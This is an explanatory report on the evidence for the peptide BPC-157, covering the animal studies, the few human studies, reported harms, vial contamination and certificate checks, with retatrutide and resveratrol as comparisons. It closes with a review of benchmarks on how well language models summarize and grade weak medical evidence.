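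Resveratrol's results in people have mostly been disappointing. In a 2011 trial with 11 obese men, it appeared to improve metabolism. Two years later, a placebo-controlled trial gave 24 obese men ten times the dose and found no improvement in their response to insulin. GlaxoSmithKline dropped its own version after some cancer patients in a trial developed kidney failure. Some results have been better, including a small gain on cognitive tests in a two-year trial of about 125 older women, published in 2021. Resveratrol is still sold as a supplement, but it has not become an approved medicine, and Entwistle and colleagues list it among the drugs that never won approval for injuries.

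Retatrutide, by contrast, worked in people. It imitates three hormones, GLP-1, GIP and glucagon, and was the first such drug to reach phase 3, the large trials that come before approval, according to Mogensen in *Blockbuster retatrutide trial signals a ‘new high-water mark’ for weight-loss drugs*. People on the highest dose lost an average of 25 percent of their weight in 80 weeks, and their knee pain and breathing during sleep improved, according to Öz (2026) in *Ozempic Rival Delivers 25% Weight Loss at Highest Dose*. Live Well News' *Top-dose retatrutide cut body weight 25% over 80 weeks* (2026) reports that the trial had 2,339 participants and that about one in nine people on the top dose stopped taking it because of side effects.

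The effect was smaller in a trial of 1,152 people who also had type 2 diabetes. Steinzor (2026), in *Retatrutide Yields Up to 20.8% Weight Loss in Obesity With T2D*, reports a 20.8 percent loss at the highest dose, while Fitness, Health and Nutrition's *A Three-Hormone Shot Faced Its Longest Test Yet in Type 2 Diabetes* (2026) gives 18.8 percent, compared with 5.1 percent on placebo. Researchers running trials like this often publish one estimate for people who stay on the drug and a lower one for everyone assigned to it, which may explain why the two articles differ.

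Retatrutide has also outperformed drugs already on the market. Healio's *Retatrutide confers greater decreases in HbA1c, weight vs. Ozempic* (2026) describes a trial in which it lowered blood sugar and weight more than Ozempic, though participants knew which drug they were getting. In the newest comparison, a double-blind trial against Lilly's own Zepbound, people on retatrutide lost 25.7 percent of their weight in 80 weeks, while those on Zepbound lost 20.3 percent, as Robinson reports in *Retatrutide Could Change Weight-Loss Drugs*. Lilly announced the result on December 7, 2026 and plans to apply for approval in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Lilly Reports Retatrutide Delivered Greater Weight Loss Than Zepbound*.

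BPC-157 and retatrutide both had impressive animal results and a mechanism that was easy to explain, but retatrutide also had earlier evidence from people. Semaglutide had already shown that imitating GLP-1 reduces weight, and Zepbound had shown the same for GLP-1 and GIP together. Only imitating glucagon was new, and predicting retatrutide's effect on blood sugar from that mechanism alone would have been unreliable, because glucagon raises blood sugar and retatrutide lowered it. In 2023 Lilly's researchers also published a randomized trial with 338 participants, in which the highest dose reduced weight by 24 percent in 48 weeks. Anyone who bought retatrutide on the gray market after that had much better evidence of benefit than any buyer of BPC-157 has had.

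BPC-157 looks more like resveratrol. It has no confirmed target, and no approved drug works in the way promoters propose that BPC-157 does. Two cases picked because their outcomes are known can't be used to estimate the odds of success, but they suggest that an AI could usefully check whether studies in people have shown that acting on the proposed pathway helps.

In Lilly's retatrutide trials, staff gave people a product of known strength, raised the dose in steps, and watched for side effects. The drug's success there is not a reason to use the products that gray-market sellers label as retatrutide, like those linked to the liver injuries in Victoria.

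## What the studies of BPC-157 show and what the vials contain

The evidence on BPC-157 comes mostly from rats in Predrag Sikiric's laboratory at the University of Zagreb, whereas Eli Lilly tested retatrutide in thousands of people. Undark reports that Sikiric has published more than 150 papers on the peptide. Wells (2026) reports in *Is There Anything BPC-157 Can’t Cure?* that Tom Bartlett, who met Sikiric for an article in The Atlantic's December 2026 issue, also traced almost all the studies to him.

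### The laboratory in Zagreb

Sikiric told Undark for *A Peptide, a Secretive Scientist, and a Debate Over Evidence* (2026) that as a medical student in 1975, he reasoned that the stomach must make something to protect itself, because severe stress can damage its lining. In the 1980s his team collected gastric juice from clinics, separated out its compounds and tested them on animals. In 1989 they settled on a protein, and then on BPC-157, a stretch of 15 amino acids that they took to be its active part. Chemists now make BPC-157 from scratch.

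Nobody outside the team can repeat the discovery, because Sikiric has never published the amino acid sequence of the parent protein. Anna Mapp, a University of Michigan chemist who read the patent for Undark, could not tell whether the team had isolated one protein or a mixture. Researchers have found no gene for BPC-157 in the human genome or in gut bacteria. Sandor Szabo, a longtime colleague of Sikiric's, thinks the team may have misread a sequence decades ago, when the methods were cruder. Sikiric disagrees and points to images from his laboratory that he says show BPC-157 in human fetal tissue. Patricia Brubaker, a Toronto peptide scientist who uses the same staining technique, found them unconvincing.

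Szabo also asked who cares about the origin if the drug works and has no side effects. He is right that the origin doesn't matter to whether it heals tendons. But sellers often describe BPC-157 as a substance the body makes, which makes it sound safe. An AI should treat that origin as disputed. It could add that a natural origin would prove little about its safety, since the body makes insulin and an overdose of insulin can kill.

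The effects in rats are large. In one Zagreb experiment that the FDA's reviewers describe, surgeons made a 5-millimeter passage between the colon and the skin. From the third day, the passages were about 40 percent smaller in rats given BPC-157. By day 28 they seemed to have closed, while those in untreated rats had barely shrunk on the skin side. In another, BPC-157 reduced the stomach and bowel damage from huge doses of aspirin and similar painkillers by more than 75 percent.

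However, the researchers usually gave the peptide before the injury or soon after it, so we can learn little from these experiments about an injury that is already weeks old. The doses are also puzzling, because rats that got 10 micrograms per kilogram did no better than rats that got 10 nanograms, a thousandth as much. The smaller dose may already have had the full effect, or something other than the drug may have produced the result, such as the way someone scored the injuries. Researchers could find out by lowering the dose until the effect disappeared, without telling the scorers which dose each rat got.

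Sikiric also stands to gain from good results through patents and companies, which Undark found were not disclosed in the papers it reviewed. New names on a paper don't necessarily make it independent of him. Sikiric and his colleague Sven Seiwerth estimate that together they have had at least 100 doctoral students. Many are now professors who still work with them on BPC-157.

### Work from outside Zagreb

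Teams in Taiwan, South Korea, China and Turkey have also published studies of BPC-157, all with positive results and few if any side effects. The Taiwanese team reported indirect effects on two receptors involved in healing. These studies are stronger evidence than the same number of additional papers from Zagreb would be, provided the outside teams would also have published a failure. If teams that found nothing moved on to other projects, the published successes are much weaker evidence.

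PLIVA, the Croatian drug company that licensed BPC-157 in 1993, may have done the most informative outside work, because it had to decide whether to keep paying for the project. In 1995, researchers at Parke-Davis, an American company working with PLIVA, got an encouraging result when the peptide protected rats' colons from a harsh chemical given an hour later. But Michael Parnham, who joined PLIVA in 1998 as a senior scientific adviser, told Undark that the results were underwhelming. His team compared BPC-157 with the standard treatment for wounds in rats, and it barely did better, which a comparison with salt water alone couldn't have shown.

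GlaxoSmithKline bought PLIVA's research institute in 2006 and dropped the project, and the rights went back to Sikiric at the end of 2009. Sikiric says the new owner's scientists preferred their own projects. Parnham is a skeptic but partly supports him, saying a big company keeps only the parts of a small one that fit its plans. So GlaxoSmithKline's decision is not good evidence that the drug failed.

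The results for pain have been less impressive than those for wounds. Józwiak and colleagues describe an experiment in which BPC-157 relieved pain in rats with surgical cuts, but the relief wore off within six hours to four days. In mice, BPC-157 canceled morphine's effect on pain. Nobody knows whether this happens in people, but anyone taking BPC-157 with an opioid painkiller would want to know about it.

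### Every known study in people

The table lists the trial in Mexico, which the FDA's reviewers found in a US registry, and the five human studies they found in the medical literature. Edwin Lee, the Florida endocrinologist, led the three most recent studies.

| Study and year reported | What people received | People given BPC-157 | Comparison group | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers, 2002–2003 | Enema once a day for 8 days | 24 | Not stated in the FDA's summary | Meeting abstracts |
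| Ulcerative colitis, 2005 | Enema once a day for two weeks | About 26 | Placebo | Meeting abstract |
| Healthy volunteers in Tijuana, begun about 2015 | Tablets, one dose or two weeks | Unknown (42 participants planned, including placebo) | Placebo | None; team withdrew its data from the registry |
| Knee pain, 2021 | One or two injections into the joint | 16 or 17 | None | Journal article |
| Painful bladder condition, 2024 | Injections into the bladder wall, one session | 12 | None | Journal article |
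| Healthy adults, 2025 | Infusions into a vein on two days | 2 | None | Journal article |

The colitis trial is the only placebo-controlled trial with any reported results. Chemistry World's *Croatian researchers thrust into limelight as their 1990s’ peptide discovery goes mainstream* reports that PLIVA ran it and that BPC-157 never went on to a phase 3 trial. According to the FDA's summary of the abstract, 53 people took part and 46 finished. Disease activity scores fell by 3.2 points on BPC-157 and 1.6 points on placebo. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 4.8 points in favor of the drug to 1.6 points against it, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit or none.

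The difference between the BPC-157 and placebo groups, which is the result that matters, was not statistically significant in this trial. But the BPC-157 group's improvement over its own starting scores was significant and the placebo group's was not, so a seller could make the trial sound like a success without misquoting a number.

The abstract also reports that three people on BPC-157 and two on placebo left the trial because of adverse events, mainly a worsening of their colitis. *Stable Gastric Pentadecapeptide BPC 157 as a Therapy and Safety Key* (Sikiric, Seiwerth and colleagues, 2025), from the Zagreb group, nonetheless describes the colitis trials as "without adverse effects". In the earlier study of healthy volunteers, the most common complaints were headache and flatulence. The drug may not have caused any of these problems, but it is wrong to say that there were no adverse effects.

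The Tijuana trial would have been the first test of BPC-157 by mouth, which is how many people take it. In a 2025 review, Sikiric's team calls the drug safe and well tolerated in that trial but gives no data. The US registry lists the trial as canceled. *From Regeneration to Analgesia* states that researchers conducted it "on 42 patients", but 42 was the number they expected to enroll.

Lee's bladder study had the most striking result. After one treatment, 10 of the 12 patients reported that their symptoms were completely gone, and the other two reported an 80 percent improvement. That is a good reason to run a controlled trial, since every patient in this study got the peptide and rated their own symptoms.

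Sources disagree about how many people have received BPC-157 mainly because they count different studies. The FDA's five studies add up to 81 people. The systematic review covered only injuries and tissue repair, and its total of 30 matches Lee's three studies if the knee pain study is counted as 16 people. *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic* refers to "fewer than 30 subjects", probably because it counts 12 people in the knee study.

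In a study of knee pain, Lee's team injected 12 patients with BPC-157 alone and four with BPC-157 plus thymosin β4, the protein TB-500 is derived from. The four can't show what BPC-157 does by itself, but they count as people exposed to it. The FDA counts 17 patients rather than 16, perhaps because one got the injection but could not be reached afterward. The team looked back through clinic records and surveyed the patients, who had several kinds of knee pain. Reviews differ on whether seven or 11 of the 12 given BPC-157 alone had lasting relief.

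Another early study doesn't belong in the total because it tested the parent compound, BPC, rather than BPC-157. McGill University describes it as a report that BPC improved sperm movement in 10 men.

An AI that relies on a single review can repeat its mistakes. *BPC-157 as an Investigational Peptide Therapeutic* says that nobody has completed a phase 2 trial, which first tests whether a drug works in patients, but 46 people finished the colitis trial. The FDA's reviewers found BPC-157 on the World Anti-Doping Agency's prohibited list, but Józwiak and colleagues write that the agency no longer lists it as banned, a mistake that could end the career of an athlete who trusted their review.

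### The cancer dispute

Józwiak and her co-authors warned in their review that new blood vessels could feed a tumor, but they found no study that had tested this directly. The closest was an experiment on mice wasting away from colon cancer. Mice given BPC-157 kept more of their weight, and their tumors were somewhat smaller, but the difference in tumor size was not statistically significant.

Sikiric and colleagues replied that BPC-157 controls the growth of blood vessels rather than simply increasing it. Their best evidence is from the cornea, which has to stay free of vessels to remain transparent. In their experiments, injured corneas treated with BPC-157 healed without filling with vessels. They also claim that the peptide has "prominent anti-tumor potential", and point out that mice survived 2 grams per kilogram without ill effects.

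The cornea result counts against the idea that BPC-157 makes vessels grow wherever it goes, but it doesn't settle what happens in a tumor, which releases its own growth signals. The dose that mice survived is hardly relevant, because a single large dose tests for poisoning, and cancers take months or years to grow. The FDA's reviewers accepted laboratory evidence that BPC-157 does not damage genes. This makes it less likely that the peptide starts cancers, but the Polish team worried that it might feed an existing one.

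Sikiric's theory is also hard to test as he states it. He told Undark that BPC-157 promotes clotting when the body needs clotting, thins the blood when the body needs that, and grows vessels for healing but not for tumors. A theory that the drug always does whatever the body needs can explain almost any result after the fact, although some natural substances do act differently in different tissues. The theory would be more convincing if it correctly predicted what happens when another laboratory gives BPC-157 to animals with tumors.

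The Polish team answered that one group's dominance of the literature could lead to confirmation bias, according to Undark. That risk is a good reason for someone else to repeat the cornea experiments, though it doesn't refute them.

Drug developers normally run long cancer studies in animals if people will take a drug for six months or more in total. The FDA's reviewers found no such study of BPC-157, although some people, such as the Reddit user with the joint condition, have taken it for more than a year. An AI can say that nobody has shown that BPC-157 promotes or prevents cancer, and that this uncertainty matters most to people who have or have had cancer.

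### How much harm could have gone unseen

The FDA's reviewers found no serious adverse events in the five human studies, which is mildly reassuring. If a drug seriously harmed 3.7 percent of the people who take it, there would be only a 5 percent chance that 80 people could take it without serious harm to any of them. By the usual standard of 95 percent confidence, then, the studies can't rule out serious harm to about one user in 27.

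Even that estimate is optimistic for someone who injects BPC-157, because about 50 of the 81 people received it as an enema, and researchers found little or none of it in their blood. Only 31 people received it by injection or infusion. With no events in 31 people, the true rate could be as high as 9.2 percent, and the chance of missing a harm that affects one person in 100 rises from 45 to 73 percent. The infusion study had two participants, so even a harm that affects one person in ten had only a 19 percent chance of appearing.

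| People studied, none harmed | Highest rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Chance of missing a harm that strikes 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 98% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 73% |
| 80 | 3.7% | 45% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

These figures also hold only if the researchers would have noticed and recorded any harm, but the FDA's reviewers could not tell how most of the studies had monitored safety. The figures don't cover harms that take months to appear, because no study lasted longer than two weeks.

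It is harder to detect whether a substance causes a common symptom than a rare injury, because many people get the symptom without taking the substance. Suppose 10 percent of people would feel unusually anxious during a given month anyway, and BPC-157 raised that to 15 percent. A trial would need about 690 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

Far more people take BPC-157 than have taken part in studies of it. *BPC-157 'Wolverine Peptide' Use Rose 33-Fold Despite Scant Evidence* (Steinzor, 2026) describes an analysis in which language models searched US health records for mentions of the peptide and doctors checked the results. The doctors confirmed 1,039 users from 1,536 mentions. The number of new users rose from four in the first quarter of 2020 to 134 in the first quarter of 2026. These counts include only people who told a doctor, so the true number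 is higher.

The analysis counted 1,039 users but did not establish what happened to them, so it doesn't show that they used the drug safely. At the 3.7 percent rate that the studies can't exclude, about 38 of them would have suffered serious harm. Researchers could use the same records to look for such harm by comparing these patients with similar people who never took the peptide.

### The harms that users describe

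Dylan Meetze told Maxmen that he had months of fatigue and anxiety after using a BPC-157 nasal spray, and that his eyes and muscles twitched. He had tried the drug after listening to a podcast by the Stanford neuroscientist Andrew Huberman. Maxmen found similar complaints on Reddit, where people who said they had taken BPC-157 described panic attacks, insomnia, blurred vision, burning skin and severe brain fog.

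It is very hard to tell whether the peptide caused any of these symptoms. Fatigue, anxiety and insomnia are common, and people often start taking BPC-157 because they are already unwell. Users may be taking other peptides too, and usually nobody has tested what was in the bottle. The complaints may still be true, and similar complaints from many people are a reason to investigate.

The official reports have the same problems. By December 2025, the FDA's database of side effects contained three reports on BPC-157, all involving injections. One woman had redness and swelling around the injection site for nine days, but she was also injecting thymosin. A 28-year-old man went to an emergency room short of breath, and the report contains little else.

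The third report is the most persuasive. A 40-year-old woman injected a research-use product containing BPC-157 and TB-500, and after a week her skin and gums darkened. The same thing happened when she later tried the product again, which makes coincidence much less likely. The darkening did not return after she stopped for good. The FDA's reviewers concluded that the product was the likely cause, but they couldn't tell whether BPC-157, TB-500 or something else in the vial was responsible.

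Three reports are very few for a drug with thousands of users, but compounding pharmacies generally did not have to report side effects to the FDA, and a person who bought a vial online may not want to tell a government agency about it.

Reviewers disagree even about the animal evidence on safety. In their review, Józwiak and colleagues write that rats and dogs injected for 28 days showed no apparent changes compared with untreated animals. The FDA's reviewers saw possible warning signs in the same experiment, including changes in clotting and increases in a liver enzyme, blood sugar and blood fats. Nobody has run a longer study to find out whether those signs were real. Józwiak and colleagues also mention in passing that BPC-157 can cause pain or tissue death when injected in water or saline. That deserves more attention, since people who inject the peptide usually mix it with water.

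### What is in the vial

Even a perfect trial of BPC-157 would be of little use to someone whose vial held something else. The plain peptide and its acetate salt are different ingredients, and the FDA's reviewers found it unclear which one was used in the human studies. Five milligrams of the salt contains less peptide than five milligrams of the plain form, because part of the salt's weight is acetic acid. The Zagreb team first made the plain form in a laboratory, so it is synthetic too, although Worst Pills, Best Pills describes it as the natural peptide and the acetate as the synthetic one.

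Gounder cites a 2026 preprint covering about 6,400 peptide samples that buyers and sellers had sent to a testing laboratory. More than a third contained a dose at least 10 percent higher or lower than the one on the label. The share for the whole market could be higher or lower, because the samples weren't random. Sellers may send in their best batches, and buyers may send in the vials that worry them.

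For BPC-157, an error of 10 percent is probably one of the smaller problems, since nobody knows the right dose. A vial that contains bacteria or no peptide is much worse. Gounder describes a vial labeled as retatrutide that a CBS News reporter bought for $90 at a Brooklyn corner store. Scientists at the University of Iowa found filler, 13 bacterial colonies and no peptide in it. One vial can't show how often this happens, and this one wasn't sold as BPC-157, but it does show that a buyer can't rely on the label.

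BPC-157 capsules may not contain what their labels say, though people who take them may think they are better protected because the product looks like an ordinary supplement. In *Presence and Quantity of Botanical Ingredients With Purported Performance-Enhancing Properties in Sports Supplements* (2023), Pieter Cohen and colleagues reported tests of 57 products sold in the United States. Twenty-three contained no detectable amount of the ingredient on the label, and only six were within 10 percent of the stated amount. Seven contained an ingredient that the FDA prohibits. The researchers weren't looking for peptides, so these rates don't carry over to BPC-157 capsules.

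Sellers usually answer doubts about quality with a certificate of analysis. The FDA's reviewers found that most certificates for BPC-157 listed little more than purity. One company that had asked the FDA to allow BPC-157 supplied a certificate with a purity of 98.34 percent and no information about the impurities. These could include peptide chains with an amino acid missing, which are hard to distinguish from BPC-157 and might provoke an immune reaction.

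A high purity figure also doesn't show whether a vial is safe to inject. Endotoxins, which are fragments of bacteria, can cause fever even after the bacteria are dead. The usual US limit for an injection is roughly 35 billionths of a gram for a 70-kilogram adult. One percent of a 5-milligram vial is more than a thousand times that amount, so a powder could be 99 percent pure and still make someone ill. Neither company that asked the FDA to allow BPC-157 included an endotoxin test in its certificate.

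A certificate also may not apply to the vial the buyer receives, as Madden-Smith's purchase in New Zealand showed. Even a genuine certificate for the right batch of powder can't rule out mistakes made later, when someone dissolves the powder and fills the vials.

That last problem also affects licensed pharmacies. Gounder points out that the October policy relies on the certificate for the raw ingredient and adds no requirement to test the finished vial. In 2012, contaminated steroid injections from the New England Compounding Center, a Massachusetts pharmacy, made 753 people ill and killed 64 of them. Gounder still thinks a licensed pharmacy is safer than a corner store, and she is surely right, because a pharmacy has to show where its ingredient came from and inspectors can visit it.

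If a user shows an AI a certificate, the AI can check whether the batch number matches the vial, whether an independent laboratory did the testing, and whether the tests covered the peptide's identity and amount as well as its purity. For an injection, it should also check that the finished product was tested for endotoxins and sterility. Most BPC-157 certificates would fail several of these checks. Even if a certificate passed them all, the user would still have a drug that nobody has properly tested in people.

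## Whether language models describe weak evidence as weak

An AI answering accurately about BPC-157 often has to say that nobody knows. This is harder than it sounds for a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because the same answer must state some claims firmly and others with doubt. It should say firmly that no published controlled trial has tested BPC-157 on injured tendons, and make clear that whether the peptide would heal them is very uncertain. Researchers have tested several parts of this ability, but mostly on models that companies have since replaced, and hardly ever with questions about peptides.

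### Calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statements are true. Suppose an AI gives each of 100 statements about medicines an 80 percent chance of being true. If about 80 are true, the AI is well calibrated at that level. If only 60 are, it is overconfident, and if 95 are, it is underconfident.

An AI can be well calibrated and still not be very useful. About 5 percent of the treatments in Ineichen's count went from animal tests to approval. An AI that gave each of them a 5 percent chance of approval would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would give the same answer for retatrutide as for resveratrol.

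Calibration is hard to measure on a question like whether BPC-157 heals tendons, because the answer isn't known. Even if an AI said 30 percent and a trial later succeeded, that wouldn't show the estimate was wrong, since things with a 30 percent chance happen fairly often. Researchers need many questions with known answers. They can use questions that science has already settled, but a model may have learned those answers in training. They can compare a model's ratings with experts' ratings of the same evidence, but this measures agreement with the experts rather than calibration. Or they can ask about future events and wait, which for a new drug can take ten years.

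Chatbots also seldom give percentages. They write "may help" or "studies suggest", and readers have to guess how much confidence these phrases imply. Most studies therefore examine a model's wording or have it choose from a fixed list of answers.

To describe weak evidence properly, a language model has to include a study's limitations when summarizing it, judge how good the evidence is, and say when the answer isn't known. A model can have one of these skills without the others. For example, it might repeat every qualification in a rat study and still treat the study as good evidence about people.

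### Keeping a study's limits in the summary

A series of small changes can make a summary misleading, even if each one looks like ordinary editing. The sentences in this table are a made-up example, not real model output.

| Constructed sentence | What the reader no longer learns |
|---|---|
| In rats with a cut Achilles tendon, BPC-157 improved healing over 14 days compared with salt water. | (Starting point) |
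| BPC-157 improved tendon healing in rats. | The type of injury, the length of the experiment and the comparison |
| BPC-157 improves tendon healing. | That the patients were rats, and that this was one result in the past |
| BPC-157 is worth considering for a tendon injury. | That the advice comes from an experiment at all |

Adding "may" to the third sentence makes it sound careful, but the reader still doesn't find out about the rats.

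Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often models make changes like these. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were based on a set of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals and half from general science journals. The other 600 were summaries of full medical articles.

The two researchers counted three kinds of overgeneralization, meaning a summary whose conclusion is broader than the study's own. The first kind turns a result about the participants into a claim about a whole category. For example, a trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo for 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option". The second changes the past tense to the present, so one study's finding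 that coffee "did not" cause more extra heartbeats becomes a general claim that it "does not". The third turns a finding into advice.

Across all the models, the odds that a summary contained a broad conclusion were twice the odds for the original abstract. The best-known result comes from comparing the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries of the same articles that medical experts wrote for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The models' odds of including a broad conclusion were 4.85 times those of the experts (confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

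The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but the figure is a ratio of odds, not of frequencies. If 40 percent of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76 percent, slightly less than twice as many. The comparison also covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, and the human writers in it were unusually careful. The researchers point out that a university press office might well exaggerate more than *Journal Watch* does.

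The models differed greatly. The next table shows how many of each newer model's summaries of 100 medical abstracts added a broad conclusion that the abstract did not have. Twenty of the abstracts already had one, so the maximum is 80.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request that also said to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
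| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summarizing research because none of the three Claude versions differed significantly from the abstracts in how often they gave broad conclusions, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close. Its odds of a broad conclusion were about 2.3 times those of the abstracts, compared with 2.4 times for ChatGPT-4.5, and only the ChatGPT-4.5 result was statistically significant. ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 did considerably worse than their older counterparts, GPT-4 Turbo and LLaMA 2, so we can't assume that this problem will go away as models improve.

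Every model in the table that got both requests, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drew broad conclusions more often when asked for accuracy. Across the models, the instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may cause it, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant think of one. The instruction may also have led models to write longer summaries, which would have had more chances to be counted, since the researchers counted any summary with at least one broad claim.

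A more specific instruction might work better. The researchers propose that developers make their systems report results in the past tense, which none of the study's three prompts required. For animal studies, developers could also tell the system to name the species in every sentence about a result, which would be just as easy to follow and quick for a reader to check.

Broad conclusions were also less likely at a lower temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. At 0, the least random value, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76 percent lower than at 0.7. This is of little help to ordinary users, since most chatbots don't let them change the temperature.

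The researchers judged models against the original abstract and did not check whether the abstract's conclusions were justified. This matters a lot for BPC-157, because a model that faithfully repeated the confident claims in the review by Józwiak and colleagues would get a perfect score. The researchers also didn't separately count cases where a model left out the species, so we can't tell from their figures how often "in rats" disappears.

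*Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, suggests that newer models have the same tendency. Language models in the study rated scientific conclusions, and generic claims such as "the drug improves healing", higher than either laypeople or experts did. In free responses, ChatGPT-5 preferred generic wording for reporting science, while people clearly disliked it. A model that rates such sentences as more credible than its readers do will probably write too many of them.

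### Judging how good the evidence is

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, tested whether models can judge studies for themselves. Their benchmark, MedEvidence, has 284 questions taken from 100 Cochrane reviews. For each question, a model received the studies the reviewers had used, as full text where possible and otherwise as abstracts. It then had to say whether an outcome was higher, lower or no different with one treatment than with another, whether the effect was uncertain, or whether there was too little data to tell.

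The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of the questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4 percent. Random guessing among five answers would have matched about 20 percent. Models trained further on medical text did no better than the general models they came from, and usually worse.

Accuracy rose steadily with the reviewers' GRADE certainty rating, so the models did worst where the evidence was weakest. All 24 models did poorly when the right answer was "uncertain effect". Even the better ones rarely chose that answer and often confused it with "no difference". An AI that made the same error about BPC-157 would say it doesn't work, when it hasn't been adequately tested.

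One question that every model got wrong was about schools during the covid-19 pandemic. A trial had compared ten days of isolation for pupils' contacts with daily testing that let them keep attending. The Cochrane reviewers judged the effect on infections uncertain because many test results for staff were missing and the confidence interval was wide. DeepSeek V3, which had the full article, reported that the trial had found no significant difference, answered "no difference", and mentioned neither problem.

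Models did much better when the individual studies agreed with the review. DeepSeek V3 got 92 percent of those questions right, but only 41 percent of the questions where no study agreed. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the team used DeepSeek V3 to decide whether each study agreed. The pattern is still worrying for BPC-157. Nearly all the studies are favorable, but the reviewers who read them rated the evidence very low, so a model that accepts its sources' conclusions will get the answer wrong.

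The team also tested an expert-guided prompt that told the models to take the role of a Cochrane reviewer, describe each study's design and participants, and grade it on a scale from reviews of randomized trials down to expert opinion and studies of mechanisms. The prompt helped the five weakest models, but several of the best got worse, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 percent. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, so the grading rules did not make the models skeptical enough.

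MedEvidence is less informative about BPC-157 than it appears. If a Cochrane review concluded that a treatment "may reduce" something, the correct answer was "lower", so models weren't penalized for sounding too sure. When reviewers estimated a benefit but said they were very uncertain about it, MedEvidence excluded the question as ambiguous. The human studies of BPC-157 would lead to that kind of conclusion. The questions whose answer was "uncertain effect" also came mostly from weak evidence, so it is hard to tell whether models struggle with weak evidence in general or mainly with choosing that answer.

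Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 downloadable models to grade the evidence for thousands of clinical claims that experts had graded on four levels. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple statistical method that used the numbers inside the models as they processed each claim did noticeably better, with a median score of 71.8 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

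This result suggests that a model's stated grade can be less accurate than the information available to it would allow. It doesn't establish that models detect weak evidence without reporting it, because the wording of a claim also provides clues to its grade, and 71.8 is far from reliable. The models were also small enough to run on local machines, with at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and the chatbots most people use may do better.

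AI systems can also rate evidence as weaker than it is. *CalBrief* (2026) tested a system that sorted papers into categories and rated the strength of the evidence before it wrote a briefing. The system's ratings were consistently too low, and the same language models did better when the researchers asked them directly. An AI that called all evidence weak would happen to be right about BPC-157, but it would also play down the large trials behind semaglutide, and its users would have no reason to believe its warnings.

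For BPC-157, an AI can avoid much of this difficulty by finding and repeating human reviewers' existing rating of the evidence. This depends on the AI finding the review rather than a seller's page, and it won't work for a peptide such as KPV unless someone has published a similar review.

### Saying that nobody knows

Researchers call it abstention when a model declines to answer because it can't be confident. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Knowing When to Abstain* with multiple-choice medical questions, some from US licensing exams. They had another model remove details needed to reach the right answer, such as a key symptom, and gave the tested models the option of not answering.

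Human annotators judged that abstaining was the right response to about 78 percent of the altered questions they examined. The models abstained on only 13 percent of the questions where they should have. When they did abstain, they were right 71 percent of the time. The sample seems to have been small, since the percentages match 49 questions, of which 38 called for abstention and the models abstained on five of those. With so few questions, the true figure could easily be twice as high as 13 percent, which would still be poor.

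Giving the models an explicit option to abstain made more difference than removing information from the questions, so a model may answer partly because nothing in the task suggests that it could decline. Larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Letting Alibaba's Qwen models reason at length before answering made them slightly more accurate and slightly less likely to abstain.

AbstentionBench, a broader test that Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, had similar results. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including questions with false premises and questions that nobody can answer. Models trained to reason were worse at abstaining than similar models without that training. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) summarize AbstentionBench as showing that frontier models "almost never abstain when they should".

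Wang and colleagues found that asking an AI the same question several times can be a misleading way to check its confidence. They used a small model in a system that produced eight answers to each licensing exam question. On 746 questions, all eight answers agreed from the start, but 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set of expert questions, 79 percent of the unanimous answers were wrong. Eight answers from one model are no more independent than eight rat experiments from one laboratory, because an error learned in training will affect them all.

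The team learned more by giving the model documents that argued against its unanimous answer and asking again. Wrong answers changed 14 to 26.5 percent of the time, and right ones only 3.3 to 5.5 percent. A user could try something similar by asking an AI for the best evidence against its answer. This is a weak check, though, because most of the wrong answers did not change.

The questions in these medical tests had answers that the model lacked the knowledge or details to find, whereas nobody yet knows whether BPC-157 heals tendons. HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in May 2025, makes a similar distinction. It scores answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria that 262 doctors helped write, and one of its seven themes is how a model responds under uncertainty. Doctors separated uncertainty that more information from the user could clear up from uncertainty that it could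 not. An undiagnosed sore shoulder is an example of the first kind, and a good answer asks questions about it. The uncertainty about BPC-157 is the second kind, because more details about the user's shoulder wouldn't show whether the substance works.

OpenAI's best model at the time, o3, scored 60 percent on HealthBench, and the older GPT-4o scored 32 percent. These overall scores combine how well a model handles uncertainty with different skills, such as sending people to an emergency room when they need one. A high score therefore doesn't mean a model will tell someone that nobody knows whether a peptide works.

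### Answers to questions about health and fitness

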